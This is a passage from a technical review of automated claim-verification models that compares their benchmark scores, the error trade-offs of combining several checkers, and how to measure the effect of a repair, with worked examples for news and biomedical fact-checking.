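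To limit the damage, Jeon and Lee also tried giving GraphCheck only the claims that the plain verifier had rejected. This raised the four-hop score with search results to 63.1. Of the 2,015 rejected claims, GraphCheck accepted 327, which corrected 222 false rejections and created 105 false acceptances. Corrections far outnumbered new errors at three hops (117 to 40) but only slightly at two (52 to 46). A tool whose claims mostly need one or two documents would gain little from GraphCheck, which also needs a large model to build the graphs.

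### Larger models and current scores

Seo and colleagues found that large models with nine worked examples in the prompt did best. On all the claims with corrected labels, o1 reached a macro F1 of 88.7, Llama 3.1 405B 86.5 and Llama 3.3 70B 84.8, against 83.8 for ClearCheck and 81.2 for MiniCheck 7B. ClearCheck closed more than half of the gap between MiniCheck 7B and o1 on HoVer, and about two-fifths of it on CoverBench. A larger model is therefore most useful for claims that need several facts. The prompt still needs care, since the same nine examples lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on SciFact by about eight claims.

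Newer systems have similar scores on the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard. Most of the top systems are decision models, which return a probability for a question with fixed answers and don't write text. *GauntletScore* records the published scores as of 15 November 2026 and compares them with its own system, which combines several models. The averages weight the eleven datasets equally.

| System | Parameters | Average | AggreFact-CNN | WiCE |
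|---|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | several models | 79.5 | 76.5 | 81.9 |
| nimble-v4-max | 27 billion | 79.5 | 67.6 | 87.1 |
| Clef | 27 billion | 79.0 | 67.3 | 85.8 |
| Decider v1.2 | 27 billion | 78.7 | 65.5 | 87.1 |
| Jev 1.13.0 | not given | 78.7 | 67.2 | 83.9 |
| d1-ultra | not given | 78.5 | 63.9 | 82.7 |
| nimble-v4 | 9 billion | 77.8 | 67.8 | 85.1 |

MiniCheck 7B's 77.4 is only about 2 points below the top. GauntletScore's 95% interval runs from 78.5 to 80.5, so the order of the first few systems means little. ThinknCheck-Science's 79.2 would place it among them despite its having only one billion parameters, though it was trained on the benchmark's development portion. The differences between datasets are larger and more useful, because a developer who checks long news summaries would choose a different system from one who checks Wikipedia citations.

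### Combining several checkers

Genstrata, the company that sells GauntletScore, built it from three commercial models called readers. Readers A and B are cheap decision models that judge every claim. The system also uses Reader C, a general frontier model, unless A and B both find the claim supported with high confidence, which happened for only 20% of the test claims. It also asks the readers about parts of a claim, and counts evidence against the claim only when two readers agree.

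The combination changed the balance of errors much more than it changed balanced accuracy. Over the eleven datasets, Reader A alone wrongly accepted 33% of unsupported claims and wrongly rejected 11% of supported ones, while GauntletScore wrongly accepted 23% and wrongly rejected 18%. GauntletScore's balanced accuracy was 1.7 points higher than Reader A's, but on a sample of 2,992 claims it was statistically indistinguishable from Reader C's.

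On AggreFact-CNN, GauntletScore's balanced accuracy was 9.3 points higher than Reader A's, though both made 49 errors on 558 claims. Reader A made 36 false acceptances and 13 false rejections, while GauntletScore made 24 and 25. GauntletScore scored higher because unsupported summaries are rare in this dataset, so each false acceptance lowers balanced accuracy more than a false rejection does. One of its extra rules, which compares numbers in the claim with numbers in the document, rejected 29 unsupported claims across the benchmark but also 107 supported ones.

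Combining many small models is another option. *GauntletScore* describes RAIM, which weighs the verdicts of ten open models with four to nine billion parameters each. RAIM scored about 2.9 points below a frontier model and cost roughly one sixty-fourth as much.

#### Requiring two checkers to agree

A simpler combination accepts a claim only when two different verifiers both accept it. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* tested a rule of this kind, which turns every disagreement into "not enough evidence", on three language models, each paired with the same entailment model. The rule overturned many of Qwen3's correct verdicts on scientific and clinical claims. Macro F1 over the three labels fell for all three models, by between 4.0 points (Mistral) and 5.4 points (Qwen3). The next table merges the labels into two, and its figures after pairing are approximate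 because they come from rounded rates.

| Language model | False rejections | False acceptances | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26% → 42% | 8% → 4% | 83 → 77 |
| Qwen3 8B | 37% → 51% | 3% → 2% | 80 → 73 |
| Mistral 7B | 18% → 38% | 20% → 10% | 81 → 76 |

Wrong rejections compound here as they do when claims are split. The entailment model accepted 68% of supported claims and Llama 3.1 accepted 74%. If their errors were independent, both would have accepted 50% of these claims, but both accepted 58%. The pair also made more errors of each kind than Qwen3 alone, which would have taken less compute.

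The entailment model was unusually poorly suited to the pairing because its decision rule almost never let it answer "not enough evidence". In most disagreements, the language model had correctly given that answer. A better rule might make the pairing less harmful, but requiring both verifiers to accept a claim will reject more true claims than either does alone.

When Qwen3 and the entailment model gave the same verdict, that verdict was correct 91% of the time, compared with 81% for Qwen3 overall. A developer could accept those verdicts automatically and send the other claims to a person or a larger model, but with this pair, 69% of claims would need to be sent on.

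### Measuring before and after

Most published evaluations report a better average, but few report how the fix affected the failures it wasn't aimed at. The table lists what to measure again after a fix.

| Repair | Failure it targets | Damage to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop training data | aggregation failure | true claims rejected with complete evidence |
| Examples from the target domain | over-cautiousness in that domain | false acceptances there, and lower scores elsewhere |
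| Splitting claims | false acceptance of long claims with one wrong detail | more false rejections as the number of subclaims grows |
| Larger model or worked examples | mainly aggregation failure | over-cautious rejection of scientific claims, higher cost |
| Requiring agreement to accept | false acceptance in general | false rejections |

A tester can run the comparison in four steps:

1. **Freeze the test.** Both versions get the same claims, documents and decoding settings. Each version's threshold comes from separate claims, so that a change in the scale of the scores doesn't pass for a repair.
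2. **Measure the three failures in every domain.** This means false acceptances at high and at low word overlap, false rejections of claims that the document implies without stating, and the share of complete and incomplete document pairs that the verifier gets right both times.
3. **Compare verdicts claim by claim.** For each kind of error, the tester counts the errors that disappeared and the new ones, and applies McNemar's test to the two counts.
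4. **Fix the exchange rate in advance.** Someone who knows how people will use the verifier decides how many extra false rejections are worth one fewer false acceptance.

#### A news summarizer

Suppose a publisher uses a verifier with Reader A's error rates and is considering GauntletScore. One in ten of its summaries is unsupported. AggreFact-CNN stands for summaries of several sentences and AggreFact-XSum for one-sentence summaries. Out of 1,000 summaries, the published rates give these errors:

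| Summaries | Checker | False acceptances, of 100 | False rejections, of 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| several sentences | Reader A | 63 | 23 |
| several sentences | GauntletScore | 42 | 45 |
| one sentence | Reader A | 25 | 212 |
| one sentence | GauntletScore | 15 | 316 |

For the longer summaries, switching would help the publisher avoid 21 false acceptances but add 22 false rejections. The switch is worthwhile if publishing a false summary does more harm than having an editor recheck a true one, which is nearly always the case in news. For one-sentence summaries, it would avoid 10 false acceptances but add 104 false rejections, so it is worthwhile only if publishing a false summary does more than ten times as much harm as rechecking a true one.

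The figures for longer summaries rest on only 57 unsupported claims, and GauntletScore caught 12 more of them than Reader A. Someone should reread those labels first, because if half of the 12 were really supported, the break-even point would at least double. The publisher could also try a cheaper repair by splitting its summaries into sentences, keeping its current verifier, and measuring how many false rejections that adds. GauntletScore corrected 15 of Reader A's verdicts on these summaries, and 8 of those corrections came from reading the summary one sentence at a time.

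#### A biomedical tool

Now suppose a tool checks statements about medical papers and 600 of every 1,000 statements are supported. Its developers want a model with at most eight billion parameters. The rates from the scientific and clinical claims give the following errors.

| Checker | False rejections, of 600 | False acceptances, of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 108 | 80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 156 | 33 |
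| Qwen3 8B | 222 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and entailment model | 252 | 17 |

Llama 3.1 made 66 fewer false rejections than Qwen3 but 20 more false acceptances, so Qwen3 is the better choice if a false acceptance is more than about 3.3 times as harmful as a false rejection, as it probably is in a medical tool. Qwen3 also accepted 2 of the 152 contradicted claims in the study, while Llama 3.1 accepted 32 and Mistral 57.

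The remaining failure is then Qwen3's rejection of 37% of supported claims. Multi-hop training data are a poor match, because nearly all the evidence in SciFact is a single sentence, and ClearCheck's gain there was one claim. Examples from biomedical papers fit the problem better, but SciFact's development set, with 124 supported claims, is too small to judge the result. If training removed 15 false rejections and caused 6 new ones, McNemar's test would give $9/\sqrt{21} \approx 1.96$, right at the edge of significance. The developers would need several hundred supported claims not used in training, and at least as many contradicted and unmentioned ones, counted separately. If the retrained model accepted 20 of the 152 contradicted claims instead of 2, the main reason for choosing Qwen3 would be gone.
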